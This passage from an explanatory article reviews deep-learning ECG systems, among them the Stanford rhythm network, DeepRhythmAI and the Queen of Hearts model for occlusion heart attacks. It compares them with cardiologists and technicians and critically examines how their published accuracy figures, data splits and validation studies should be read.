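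A final layer turns the result for each 1.28-second stretch into 12 probabilities that add up to 1. During training, the researchers compared these with the label a technician had given the same stretch, using a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the technician's label. If the technician marked atrial fibrillation and the network gave it a probability of 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1. If the network gave it 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. For a strip with n labels, where p is the probability that the network gives to the technician's label for a stretch, the total is:

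penalty = −(1/n) × (ln p for stretch 1 + ln p for stretch 2 + … + ln p for stretch n)

An algorithm calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to the next batch of 128 strips. Hannun and colleagues set aside a tenth of the patients and kept the version of the network that made the fewest errors on those patients' strips.

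The training set contained 91,232 strips from 53,549 patients. One senior technician labelled each strip, marking where each rhythm began and ended. The researchers included extra examples of rare rhythms because a network trained almost entirely on normal beats could achieve a low training loss by classifying everything as normal.

### The comparison with cardiologists

The test set contained 328 strips from 328 other patients. Nine cardiologists, eight of them specialists in heart rhythm, formed three committees of three, and each committee discussed a third of the strips until it agreed on the labels. The six cardiologists who were not on a strip's committee then labelled that strip on their own. Hannun and colleagues scored the network and these individual cardiologists against the committees' labels.

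They used the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. It is twice the product of the two, divided by their sum, so a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a positive predictive value of 60% scores 0.72. Either many missed cases or many false alarms will produce a low score. The table gives the F1 scores for naming the rhythms present anywhere in a strip.

| Label | Network | Average cardiologist |
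|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 0.933 | 0.910 |
| Atrial fibrillation or flutter | 0.831 | 0.686 |
| Atrioventricular block, serious forms | 0.808 | 0.761 |
| Wenckebach, a usually harmless form of block | 0.780 | 0.738 |
| Supraventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from above the ventricles | 0.693 | 0.564 |
| Ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm from the ventricles | 0.681 | 0.769 |
| Idioventricular rhythm, a slower rhythm from the ventricles | 0.818 | 0.720 |
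| Junctional rhythm, which starts near the atrioventricular node | 0.789 | 0.679 |
| Ectopic atrial rhythm, which starts in the atria outside the pacemaker | 0.596 | 0.536 |
| Bigeminy, in which every second beat is an extra one | 0.870 | 0.853 |
| Trigeminy, in which every third beat is an extra one | 0.864 | 0.812 |
| Noise | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| Average, weighted by frequency | 0.837 | 0.780 |

The network scored higher than the average cardiologist on every label except ventricular tachycardia, one of the most dangerous. It found 94.1% of ventricular tachycardia cases, against the cardiologists' 78.4%, but raised more false alarms. Hannun and colleagues reviewed its 16 false alarms and considered them very reasonable. Ten were idioventricular rhythms, which differ from ventricular tachycardia only in being slower than 100 beats a minute, and seven of these did reach 100 at times. When the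 researchers relabelled those seven as ventricular tachycardia, the network's F1 rose to 0.82. They compared this with 0.77 for the cardiologists, which appears to be the score from before the relabelling. Changing labels after examining only the network's mistakes favours the network, although the review does show how arbitrary the boundary between the two rhythms is.

The committees' answers were uncertain. Individual cardiologists agreed with one another 72.8% of the time, and the network tended to confuse the same pairs of rhythms that they did. Some strips may have no answer that every expert would accept, because they show only a single lead for 30 seconds and come without the patient's history.

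The test strips also differed from what a monitor records in practice, because the researchers had picked patients with abnormal rhythms. Recordings in this dataset averaged 10.6 days, or about 715,000 stretches of 1.28 seconds. If the network ran over an average recording at the 99.6% specificity that the cardiologists achieved for ventricular tachycardia, it would wrongly flag about 2,900 stretches, or about an hour in total. The true figure could be much lower, since most of a typical recording is easier to label than the test strips. Still, Hannun and colleagues warn that long recordings would produce a non-trivial number of false diagnoses unless developers added further steps.

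The researchers also retrained the network on a public collection with four labels, where its F1 of 0.83 was among the best in a competition. This shows that the design works on other data, but it was not external validation, which would test the finished network at an institution that supplied none of its training data. According to *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology*, the network matched cardiologists under study conditions, but the results do not establish that it would outperform them in routine practice. iRhythm Technologies, which makes the Zio monitor, paid for the labelling, and two of its employees were among the researchers.

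### The move to twelve leads

The single-lead patch cannot replace the standard recording that clinicians use for most decisions. Ribeiro, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic diagnosis of the 12-lead ECG using a deep neural network*, used 2,322,513 twelve-lead ECGs from a public telehealth service in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais. Primary care clinics there send tracings to cardiologists elsewhere, so the service had an archive of recordings with expert reports.

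The network is similar to the Stanford one but has about a quarter as many layers. It takes in all twelve leads at once. It gives each of its six categories a separate score between 0 and 1, because one patient can have both atrial fibrillation and a bundle branch block.

Labelling two million ECGs by hand was impractical. Ribeiro and colleagues had a program extract diagnoses from the cardiologists' written reports and compared them with the output of a rule-based ECG program. They accepted a diagnosis when the two sources agreed and applied further rules to many of the disagreements. Medical students, supervised by a cardiologist, reviewed the remaining 34,512 recordings over several months. For the 827 test recordings, two cardiologists worked independently and a third settled their disagreements. The F1 scores were as follows:

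| Abnormality | Cases in the test | Network | Cardiology residents | Emergency residents | Medical students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block (slow conduction to the ventricles) | 28 | 0.897 | 0.776 | 0.719 | 0.732 |
| Right bundle branch block | 34 | 0.944 | 0.917 | 0.852 | 0.928 |
| Left bundle branch block | 30 | 1.000 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.915 |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow normal rhythm) | 16 | 0.882 | 0.882 | 0.848 | 0.750 |
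| Atrial fibrillation | 13 | 0.870 | 0.769 | 0.696 | 0.706 |
| Sinus tachycardia (fast normal rhythm) | 36 | 0.960 | 0.882 | 0.946 | 0.873 |

The network matched or beat all three groups in every row, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. With 13 cases of atrial fibrillation, one missed patient lowers sensitivity by almost eight percentage points. The network was also compared with doctors in training and students, who are easier to beat than the cardiologists in the Stanford test.

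Most of the network's errors involved borderline measurements. For example, it might call a heart rate just above 50 beats a minute sinus bradycardia, although the definition requires a rate below 50. A rule-based program gets such cases right if it measures the rate correctly, because the limit is in its code, whereas a network has to learn the limit from examples. Ribeiro and colleagues did not test the network on heart attacks or enlarged chambers, and they expected that complex tracings would still need specialists.

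### Why benchmark scores run high

Many other ECG networks have higher reported scores than these two, but much of the difference comes from how researchers divide their data.

The most widely used public collection, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, consists of 48 half-hour recordings from 47 patients, made at Beth Israel Hospital between 1975 and 1979. At 75 beats a minute, each recording contains 2,250 beats. If a researcher shuffles all the beats and trains on 80% of them, about 1,800 beats from each recording go into the training set and the other 450 into the test set. One person's beats look much alike from minute to minute, and they differ from other people's because hearts, chests and electrode positions differ. The network can label the test beats by their resemblance to the same patient's training beats, and it may have learned little that applies to a new patient. This is a form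 of leakage, in which information about the test answers gets into the training data.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *DeepArrhythmia* that some of the strong published results on classifying single beats may depend on this kind of overlap. They kept their own test patients out of every stage of training.

The remedy is to put all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set, but many researchers have not done so. The American standard for testing rhythm algorithms does not say how to divide the data. In *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification*, Silva, Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 122 papers, most of them chosen because they are often cited, and found that only a minority properly allowed for practical constraints such as separating patients. They note that scores tend to fall when researchers do separate patients.

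Leakage matters less when each patient contributes few recordings. Ribeiro and colleagues split their archive both at random and by patient, and found no significant difference in performance. Their patients had an average of 1.4 ECGs each, so most test recordings came from patients with no recordings in the training set. The Stanford group used different patients for training and testing from the start.

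Researchers sometimes cannot guarantee that the training and test sets contain different patients. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026) describes a network for finding an extra electrical connection between the atria and the ventricles, which distorts the start of the QRS complex in a way that is stable for each patient. One of the public collections used for the network has no patient identifiers. The researchers looked for near-identical recordings across the two sets and found none among the patients with the condition, but they acknowledge that this check could miss two tracings taken from the same patient years apart.

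A network can also learn differences between recording systems instead of signs of disease. The European Society of Cardiology's *ECG Analysis to Predict Cardiovascular Diseases*, a commentary from its working group on digital cardiology, examines a model that sorted images of ECG printouts into four groups with up to 99.29% accuracy. Some images came from a system that kept signal frequencies up to 100 Hz and others from systems that cut them off at 25 Hz, and the leads were arranged differently on the page. These differences may explain how the model separated current heart attacks from old ones, since several patients in both groups showed signs of a current attack.

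Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*, reviewed 108 studies published up to May 2026. Studies of arrhythmia on public benchmarks frequently reported accuracy above 95%, and some approached or exceeded 99%, but results in larger clinical cohorts were more moderate. A network trained on 180,112 ECGs had an average F1 of 0.887, and another's AUROC fell from 0.99 on its own test set to 0.97 on patients in Germany. Elhussain and colleagues judged the risk of bias high in 37 of the 108 studies and low or low to moderate in only 12.

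The review's figures of 99% and 0.887 come from different studies and use different measures, so the drop does not show how much any one network's performance fell. If 90% of beats are normal, a program that calls every beat normal is 90% accurate, but its F1 for any abnormal rhythm is zero. The fall from 0.99 to 0.97 is small, and it is a cleaner comparison because both scores come from a single model. *Multiscale Feature Enhancement and Bidirectional Temporal Dependency Networks for Arrhythmia Classification* provides the closest evidence on the effect of separating patients. The same model scored lower when no patient appeared in both the training and test sets.

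### DeepRhythmAI and two weeks of heartbeats

A monitoring service needs to know how many patients would go home with a dangerous rhythm undetected, which F1 scores on selected strips don't measure. Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography*, measured this for DeepRhythmAI, a system that the Warsaw company Medicalgorithmics developed to do the technician's work and report directly to the physician.

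DeepRhythmAI combines several networks. One finds the QRS complexes and marks unreadable signal. Six others classify each beat, and the system averages their results. Three of the six cover a long stretch of the recording and combine convolution with transformer layers, which relate each part of the input to the other parts. The other three analyze fine detail around the beat. Another network, trained on long pauses and on faulty signals that resemble them, overrides the rest when the gap between beats exceeds two seconds.

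The study used recordings from 14,606 American patients whom physicians had referred for monitoring between 2016 and 2019. The recordings lasted 14 days on average and came from a two-lead device. At the time, 167 certified technicians had analysed them with the help of an older, feature-based program. The researchers ran DeepRhythmAI on the same recordings, none of which it had been trained on, and compared the results.

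Cardiologists could not label all 211,010 days of signal, so the researchers gave them a sample. A script went through the patients in random order and selected 34-second strips in which the system, the technicians or both had reported a given rhythm. It took at most one strip per patient for each rhythm and method, and stopped at 500 strips for each critical rhythm and 250 for each less urgent one. The critical rhythms were atrial fibrillation or supraventricular tachycardia lasting at least 30 seconds, a pause of at least 3.5 seconds, third-degree atrioventricular block (in which no impulses reach the ventricles), and at least ten seconds of ventricular tachycardia. Seventeen panels of three readers, mostly cardiologists, then labelled 5,235 strips beat by beat without knowing what the system or the technicians had reported.

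The researchers counted a rhythm as missed only if a method did not report it anywhere in the patient's recording. DeepRhythmAI missed 3.2 critical rhythms per 1,000 patients and the technicians missed 44.3, about 14 times as many. This ratio rose with the length of the recording, from 8 for one or two days to 18 for eight days or more. Technician fatigue could explain the increase, since fatigue does not affect software.

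| Critical rhythm | Missed per 1,000 patients: system | Missed per 1,000 patients: technicians | Positive predictive value: system | Positive predictive value: technicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.1 | 12.0 | 82% | 89% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia | 1.6 | 20.6 | 71% | 66% |
| Pause | 0.0 | 5.6 | 66% | 91% |
| Third-degree block | 0.3 | 3.8 | 51% | 76% |
| Ventricular tachycardia | 0.1 | 2.5 | 27% | 68% |

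Nearly half of the technicians' misses were supraventricular tachycardias, which are usually less dangerous than the other rhythms in the table. But the technicians also missed almost half of the patients with third-degree block, who may need a pacemaker.

The system raised more false alarms than the technicians, 12 per 1,000 days of recording against 5, or about one in every 6 recordings against one in every 14. These rates leave out cases in which the system or the technicians reported one critical rhythm as another, because a physician would have reviewed the episode anyway. The rates varied widely, with an interquartile range (the middle half of the values) of 6 to 74 for the system and 2 to 153 for the technicians.

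The system's reports of ventricular tachycardia were the most likely to be false. Per 1,000 patients, the system reported it correctly in 6.6 and wrongly in 17.7, while the technicians reported it correctly in 4.6 and wrongly in 2.2. The system therefore raised about eight additional false alarms for each additional patient it found. Across all critical rhythms, the F1 scores were almost equal, at 82.7% for the system and 81.5% for the technicians, and the two differed mainly in the kinds of errors they made.

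The developers intended that difference. In *Behind the paper*, a blog post about the study, Johnson, Måneheim and colleagues (2025) explain that they set out to minimise misses, because nobody may ever discover a missed arrhythmia, whereas the cardiologist who receives the report can correct a false alarm. This preference is sensible, but part of the system's advantage may come from a lower threshold for flagging. Technicians told to report every doubtful episode would presumably miss fewer rhythms too.

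The sampling method could not detect a rhythm that both the system and the technicians had missed. Suppose 100 patients have a certain rhythm, the system finds 90 of them, the technicians find 50, and both miss 8. The study would count only 92 patients with the rhythm and put the system's sensitivity at 98% instead of 90%. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the true sensitivity of both methods could be lower than they report. The ranking of the two methods would not change, because a patient missed by both counts as a miss for each.

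DeepRhythmAI was compared with technicians using one particular older program, and a better program might have helped them more. The comparison does not show that DeepRhythmAI outperforms cardiologists, because panels of cardiologists supplied the correct answers. Some conditions favoured the technicians, who knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, while the panels did not.

Medicalgorithmics supplied the technology and helped with the data curation and statistical analysis, and its employees wrote the script that selected the strips. Johnson designed the study before receiving consulting fees from the company, and no company employees sat on the steering committee. The code is proprietary, so other groups cannot easily repeat the work.

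The study was also retrospective. The patients had been treated years earlier on the basis of the technicians' reports, and nobody measured whether the additional findings would have prevented a stroke or a death. Reviewers weigh this limitation differently and so disagree about how mature the field is. Elhussain and colleagues call arrhythmia detection the most mature use of AI in ECG reading, mainly because so many studies report strong accuracy. Chen, Huang and Hou (2026), in *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases*, judge tools by whether they have changed care in prospective or randomised studies, and rank the detection of certain heart attacks and of weak pumping ahead of arrhythmia detection.

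### What a correct rhythm label leaves open

Suppose a 68-year-old woman wears a heart monitor for two weeks because she has fainted twice. The system detects 40 seconds of atrial fibrillation on the ninth night, and a cardiologist confirms it. Atrial fibrillation is itself a disorder, so this label is about as close to a diagnosis as a classifier gets.

Her physician still has to find out why she has atrial fibrillation. An overactive thyroid, a diseased valve and heavy drinking can all cause it, and each needs its own treatment. The physician also has to decide whether it explains her fainting, since she was asleep during the episode. If she fainted again on day four and the recording shows a normal rhythm at that moment, the fainting probably has another cause, perhaps a fall in blood pressure. Finally, the physician has to decide whether to prescribe an anticoagulant. That decision depends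 on her risk of bleeding, her risk of stroke and how much 40 seconds of atrial fibrillation adds to her stroke risk, none of which is included in the 12 labels.

In other cases the label is too coarse to guide treatment. The Stanford network has one category for ventricular tachycardia and none for torsades de pointes, the fast ventricular rhythm that a long QT interval can set off. Several drugs for other ventricular tachycardias lengthen the QT interval and could make torsades worse. A clinician who receives the label "ventricular tachycardia" therefore needs to check the shape of the beats and the QT interval recorded before the episode. Treatment for third-degree block also depends on the cause, since a patient whose block comes from a drug may only need to stop taking it, while another needs a pacemaker.

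Defenders of these systems can reply that the only task at this stage is to name the rhythm. Technicians do not work out why a patient has atrial fibrillation either. They find the episodes and pass them to a physician who knows the patient. On this view, it is unfair to fault DeepRhythmAI for leaving out the cause, and the fair comparison is with technicians, as Johnson and colleagues made.

The reply is right about the division of labour, and a physician cannot explain a rhythm that nobody has found. Even a label alone would have been very valuable for the patients whose third-degree block the technicians missed. But the reply relies on the physician to catch the system's errors, and the physician cannot catch episodes that the system fails to flag, because they never reach the report. With no technician in between, nobody else would look for them. The very low miss rate therefore has to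 hold on other devices and in other populations, which Johnson and colleagues did not test.

False alarms reach the physician, who may not reject them. In the Swedish study of automated ECG reports, primary care physicians left many false labels uncorrected. About 73 of every 100 ventricular tachycardia reports from DeepRhythmAI are false alarms, and Johnson and colleagues did not measure how many of these a busy cardiologist would reject.

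## Detecting blocked coronary arteries: the Queen of Hearts model

In the most dangerous kind of heart attack, a clot closes one of the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle with blood, and the muscle beyond the clot dies over the next few hours. Cardiologists reopen the artery by percutaneous coronary intervention (PCI), in which they thread a thin tube through a blood vessel to the blockage, inflate a balloon there and usually leave a metal mesh to hold the artery open. They do this in a catheter laboratory, and at night the team often has to come in from home. Patients who wait longer than 90 minutes for treatment die at three times the rate of others, according to the American College of Cardiology's *AI ECG Better Detects Severe Heart Attacks in Emergency Setting* (2025). Hospitals therefore call in the team largely on the basis of the first ECG.

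### How a blocked artery changes the tracing

During the ST segment, healthy cells in the ventricles are on their plateau at about the same voltage, so little current flows between them and the segment is flat. Cells that lose their blood supply run short of energy within minutes and leak potassium. Their resting voltage becomes less negative and their plateau becomes lower and shorter, so current flows between them and their healthy neighbours. If the full thickness of the wall is affected, the leads facing it record a raised ST segment, and leads on the opposite side often record a lowered one. If only the inner layer is affected, as with many partial blockages, the ST segment falls instead.

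The tracing keeps changing. In the first minutes, the T wave may grow tall and broad while the ST segment still looks normal. Q waves appear as heart muscle dies, and T waves often turn upside down once blood flow returns.

Guidelines set fixed limits for this pattern. Lindow, Nyström and colleagues (2026) applied these limits to Swedish patients in *Improved Detection of Acute Coronary Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*. The ST segment must be raised by at least 0.1 mV, or 1 mm on standard paper, in two neighbouring leads. In leads V2 and V3, where some elevation is normal, the limit is 2 mm for men aged 40 or over, 2.5 mm for younger men and 1.5 mm for women. A heart attack that meets these limits is an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), and the patient goes straight to the catheter laboratory. Other heart attacks are non-ST-elevation myocardial infarctions (NSTEMIs). Doctors recognise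 them from a rise in troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and most of these patients wait hours or days for an angiogram, an X-ray film of the arteries filled with dye.

The rule misses blockages for several reasons. No standard lead faces the back wall of the heart, so a blockage there may appear only as ST depression in the front leads. A patient may have the ECG before the ST segment has risen, or while blood is briefly getting past the clot. The limits also stay the same whatever the size of the QRS complex, although 1 mm of elevation means more beside a small complex than a tall one. Lindow and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the rule found only 43% of blocked arteries, and other work in which a quarter of NSTEMI patients had an artery with no flow.

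The rule can also be met when the arteries are open. Thickened heart muscle produces large voltages and repolarises abnormally, which can raise the ST segment for years. Many healthy young people have a raised segment known as early repolarisation. A bundle branch block or a pacemaker changes the order in which the ventricles recover. Guidelines do not apply the rule to patients with thickened muscle, left bundle branch block or a pacemaker, so doctors have no simple test for them.

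*A Winning Hand in Cardiology*, an article on the emergency medicine site REBEL EM, traces a proposal for reclassifying heart attacks back to the "OMI Manifesto" by the emergency physicians Steve Smith, Pendell Meyers and Scott Weingart. They would divide heart attacks into occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), in which an artery is fully or nearly blocked and needs urgent reopening, and non-occlusion myocardial infarction. In the current scheme, a man with a closed artery and half a millimetre of ST elevation has an NSTEMI and may wait until the next day for the catheterisation laboratory. In the proposed scheme, he has an OMI and goes there at once. The term STEMI includes an ECG finding as well as a cause, but OMI names only the cause, so the ECG becomes one piece of evidence among several and can be wrong.

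### What the network takes in and gives out

Powerful Medical, a company in Bratislava, trained the Queen of Hearts network to recognise OMI and offers it through PMcardio, a smartphone app. US regulators authorised it in September 2026, according to Powerful Medical (2026). A user can photograph a paper ECG, and the software converts the image back into voltages. The review *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* describes the network's input as a single 2.5-second recording of the twelve leads, about three beats at a normal heart rate.

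The design resembles the Stanford rhythm network but is much smaller. Another review, *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*, reports that two convolutional layers and six residual blocks extract features from the waveform with about 60,000 weights. Two further layers, with about 150,000 weights, combine these features into a score between 0 and 1. Powerful Medical (2023) reports a development set of 18,616 ECGs from 10,543 patients with suspected heart attacks. The labels came from angiograms, not from cardiologists' readings of the tracings.

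*Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as “Normal”* describes version 1 of the model, which reports "OMI" or "Not OMI" with high, middle or low confidence. It doesn't receive the patient's symptoms, age or blood results, and it can't compare two tracings from the same patient.

Powerful Medical's *AI-Enabled ECG Analysis Improves Diagnostic Accuracy and Reduces False STEMI Activations* (2025) also advertises "explainable visualization" of the changes behind a result. Most validation studies test the score and not the display, so there is little evidence on whether the display helps a doctor catch an error. Heat maps from a different network, trained on ECGs from Stockholm, show that it relied mainly on the last, falling part of the T wave when it recognised STEMI. Such a map shows the reader where to look on the tracing, but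 high potassium and a blocked artery can both make the T wave tall, and the map would not distinguish between them.

### How often it finds the blockage

The network's first large test covered 2,222 patients with suspected heart attacks. Later studies used different groups. Powerful Medical's *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted, ECG-Based Triage of Patients With Chest Pain* summarises a German study of more than 4,000 people, and Lindow and colleagues used the records of 24,511 people with chest pain at five Swedish emergency departments. *External validation of the PMcardio AI-ECG model for detecting occlusion myocardial infarction* (Alves, Viana and colleagues, 2026) included only patients with a confirmed heart attack at a hospital in Porto. Two American studies included only patients for whom the catheter laboratory had already been activated: the registry reported by the American College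 of Cardiology, and *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction* (Cooper, Genova and colleagues, 2025).

| Patients | Share with a blocked artery | Sensitivity: network | Specificity: network | Sensitivity: ST-elevation rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test, 2,222 suspected heart attacks | 22% | 81% | 94% | 33% |
| Germany, over 4,000 with chest pain | under 3% | 70% | not given | 29% |
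| Sweden, 24,511 with chest pain | 2% | 52% | 99% | 23% |
| Porto, 812 confirmed heart attacks | 84% | 59% | 86% | 54% |
| Houston, 304 activations | 61% | 89% | 73% | 68% |
| Three US hospitals, 1,032 activations | 58% | 92% | 81% or 92% | 71% (standard triage) |

The network beat the rule in every group, but its sensitivity ranged from 52% to 92%. Much of the difference probably comes from how patients were chosen. The American patients had already been judged to be having a heart attack, so many of their tracings must have looked alarming. The Swedish study left out patients with obvious ST elevation, whom ambulance crews took straight to the catheter laboratory. The remaining patients had subtler tracings, and the network missed 224 of their 467 blocked arteries. Its specificity was higher in Sweden than in Houston because most people with chest pain are not having a heart attack and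 have an unremarkable ECG, whereas nearly everyone in the Houston group looked like a heart attack patient.

Beating the rule is a modest achievement because the rule is weak. When Lindow and colleagues extended it with extra leads and special criteria for thickened heart muscle, bundle branch block and pacemakers, its sensitivity rose from 23% to 41%, but its specificity fell from 98% to 95%. Skilled readers are harder to beat. In the first test, ECG specialists found 73% of the blocked arteries and the network found 81%, but the specialists raised slightly fewer false alarms. In Porto, experienced cardiologists and the network each found about 59% to 60%, and the cardiologists had a higher specificity, at 90%. Alves and colleagues call for local calibration before hospitals adopt the network.

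Powerful Medical's *AI-STEMI* (2026) reports a comparison of the network with three interventional cardiologists on 33 ambiguous tracings in Lausanne. The network found all 13 blocked arteries, while the cardiologists found between 62% and 85%. The network misclassified 8 of the 33 tracings (24%), all of them false alarms among the 20 patients without a blockage.

The network can add the most by finding blockages that the rule misses. Powerful Medical's *Detecting Occlusion Myocardial Infarction with an AI-Powered ECG Model* (2026) reports that the network found two-thirds of these in a cohort of 474 American patients with suspected OMI. In Sweden, the network found 143 of 360, or 40%.

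### False activations of the catheter laboratory

An unnecessary activation exposes a patient to an invasive test and takes a team away from other patients. In the American registry, 431 of the 1,032 activations (42%) were false. The American College of Cardiology reports that the network found 553 of the 601 real heart attacks on the first ECG, while standard triage found 427, and that the network cut the false positive rate from 41.8% to 7.9%.

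That fivefold reduction is doubtful. A false positive rate of 7.9% among patients without a blocked artery implies a specificity of 92%, but the researchers also reported a specificity of 81%, which implies a false positive rate of 19%. The two figures cannot describe the same patients, though the improvement over standard triage is large with either one. In an editorial published with the study, the Mayo Clinic cardiologist Mohamad Alkhouli warned that the network's developers had built it to detect occluded arteries, not STEMI, and called for prospective validation in more varied populations.

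Houston was one of the registry's three sites, so some of its patients may appear in both studies. Cooper and colleagues' results are easier to check. Of 304 activations, 118 were false, and the network correctly cleared 86 of those patients. It also cleared 20 of the 186 patients who needed urgent treatment. Had the hospital followed the network alone, it would have avoided about four unnecessary procedures for each patient it wrongly turned away, a trade-off few doctors would accept. The study included only patients for whom the hospital's doctors had raised the alarm, so it can't show how many blocked arteries they missed.

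Lowering the threshold reduces the number of blocked arteries the network misses but increases false alarms. At the standard cut-off of 0.5, the network found 243 of the Swedish patients' blocked arteries and raised 237 false alarms. At 0.05 it found 300 and raised 818 false alarms, but it still missed 167. Some blocked arteries evidently leave little or no trace that the network can detect on the first ECG.

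### The Bolzano study of March 2026

A study presented in Lisbon in March 2026 tested patients whom the rule excludes. In *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography algorithm for detection of occlusive myocardial infarction*, Nani, Donazzan and colleagues (2026) enrolled 1,490 people who came to the central hospital in Bolzano, Italy, with symptoms of a heart attack but no ST elevation. Their abstract describes the algorithm only as a commercially available smartphone program with European certification, which fits Queen of Hearts but may fit other products too. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Outperforms Conventional Diagnosis for Certain Types of Heart Attacks* (2026) records no outside funding and no relevant interests for Federico Nani, who presented the work.

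According to a European Society of Cardiology press release (2026), the AI correctly identified the blockage in 84% of cases, compared with 42% for human ECG interpretation. The release also gives the AI's sensitivity as 77%, so the 84% must measure something else. In the published counts, the AI flagged 108 patients, 17 of them wrongly, and missed 27 blockages. It therefore found 91 of 118 blocked arteries, or 77%, while the 84% matches the share of flagged patients who had a blockage (91 of 108).

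| | Blocked artery (118 patients) | No blocked artery (1,372 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| AI flagged | 91 | 17 |
| AI cleared | 27 | 1,355 |
| Guideline pathway sent to angiography | 118 | 165 |
| Guideline pathway ruled out | 0 | 1,207 |

The 84% is the AI's positive predictive value (91 out of 108). The 42% is the share of patients sent to angiography who turned out to have a blocked artery (118 out of 283), which Nani and colleagues' abstract also calls a positive predictive value. The 42% does not mean that doctors reading the ECGs missed 58% of the blockages. The researchers published no figure for how many blockages doctors recognised from the first ECG.

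The guideline pathway necessarily found every blockage, because the researchers used its final diagnoses as the reference standard. The AI missed 23% of them, but it produced 148 fewer false alarms and needed only the first ECG. The pathway relied on repeated troponin tests, which take hours, so patients the AI flagged correctly could have reached the catheter laboratory sooner. The study did not measure whether they did. Patients with a partly open artery may still need an angiogram, so angiograms for the other 165 patients would not necessarily all have been wasted.

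### What a clinician adds to the score

Lindow and colleagues published the tracing of a 62-year-old man whose heart attack the network missed. His ECG met the ST-elevation rule, and the older computer program printed "Septal ST elevation, consider acute infarct." The network scored him 0.49, just under the cut-off for a positive result. His troponin was 1,326 ng/L, and the researchers classified his heart attack as an OMI. A doctor who saw only "Not OMI" might have sent him to wait, but the tracing would have given good reason to overrule the network. In another of their examples, the network correctly detected an OMI that the rules missed. It scored a 68-year-old woman 0.93, while the older program reported a harmless early repolarisation pattern. Her troponin was 4,820 ng/L.

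The doctor usually asks first when the pain began and whether it is still there. An almost normal ECG ten minutes after the pain starts is only weak evidence against a blocked artery, because the ST segment may not have risen yet. If the pain has stopped, the clot may have shifted and let blood through, so the ECG may look better even though the artery is still likely to close again. If a patient's history already makes a blocked artery 20% likely, a negative result from the network would lower the chance only to about 11%, based on the error rates in the Swedish study.

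A doctor who is still worried after the first ECG repeats it about every 15 minutes. Powerful Medical's *AI-Enhanced Electrocardiogram for Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports that, in 224 high-risk patients without ST elevation who all had urgent angiograms, the network missed 42% of the blocked arteries on the first ECG and 34% when it also had later ones. A clinician can also compare the tracings, which version 1 of the network cannot do because it analyzes each one separately. For example, a T wave that doubles in height over half an hour is a warning sign, even if each tracing would pass as normal on its own.

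If an older ECG shows that the ST segment was just as high three years ago, the cause is more likely to be thick muscle, early repolarisation or the scar of an old heart attack than a newly blocked artery. Bedside ultrasound can help when no old tracing exists. A region of muscle without blood stops contracting properly within minutes, so normal movement during severe pain makes a blocked artery there less likely. An old scar also moves badly, so the doctor has to ask about earlier heart attacks before relying on the scan.

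Houston's false alarms show what else can raise the ST segment. The network correctly cleared 15 of 17 patients with thickened heart muscle, the most common mimic, and all seven with left bundle branch block. It wrongly flagged seven of 16 patients whose hearts had recently stopped and restarted, when adrenaline and electric shocks can distort the tracing. It also wrongly flagged three of the four with vasospasm, in which an artery clamps shut without a clot. Those three readings count as errors because the angiogram showed no blockage to treat, but the heart muscle may well have been short of blood. Cooper and colleagues point out that an ECG can show such a shortage but not its cause. Vasospasm is treated differently, because drugs can relax the spasm.

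Even a correct OMI reading can mislead. A tear in the wall of the aorta, the body's main artery, can close off a coronary artery where it branches from the aorta. This starves the heart muscle just as a clot does, but the blood thinners given for a clot could make the tear fatal. Doctors check for a tear by asking whether the pain was sudden and tearing and by comparing the pulses and blood pressure in the two arms. Pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, can raise the ST segment in many leads, and its pain typically eases when the patient leans forward.

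Lindow and colleagues cite a model that researchers developed on the same Swedish database using ECG features, patient history and blood tests, including troponin. Its AUROC was 0.95, compared with 0.90 for Queen of Hearts. The Swedish model had the advantage of being developed on local data, and troponin results take time, but the ECG alone clearly does not contain all the information a doctor can use.

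### The dispute over the category

Supporters of the OMI category argue that the present scheme is wrong to sort patients by the height of the ST segment, because heart muscle dies when an artery is closed. In the Swedish data, 206 of the 467 patients with an OMI left hospital with a diagnosis of NSTEMI. Patients with an OMI whose first ECG did not meet the rule waited a median of 13 hours for an angiogram, compared with 2.3 hours for those whose ECG did.

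One objection is that studies define a blocked artery differently. Doctors grade the flow in a coronary artery from 0, for none, to 3, for normal. Cooper and colleagues accepted grades 0 to 2 with any rise in troponin, and even grade 3 if troponin was very high. Lindow and colleagues looked for grades 0 and 1 but also counted a severe narrowing with high troponin, and only 252 of their 467 patients had a documented complete blockage. Researchers use these broader definitions because many arteries reopen before the angiogram, and a strict definition would miss them. But high troponin shows how much heart muscle died, not whether the artery was closed at the time of the ECG. Some of the patients the network "missed" may therefore have had open arteries at that time, and its sensitivity depends on a definition that researchers have not agreed on.

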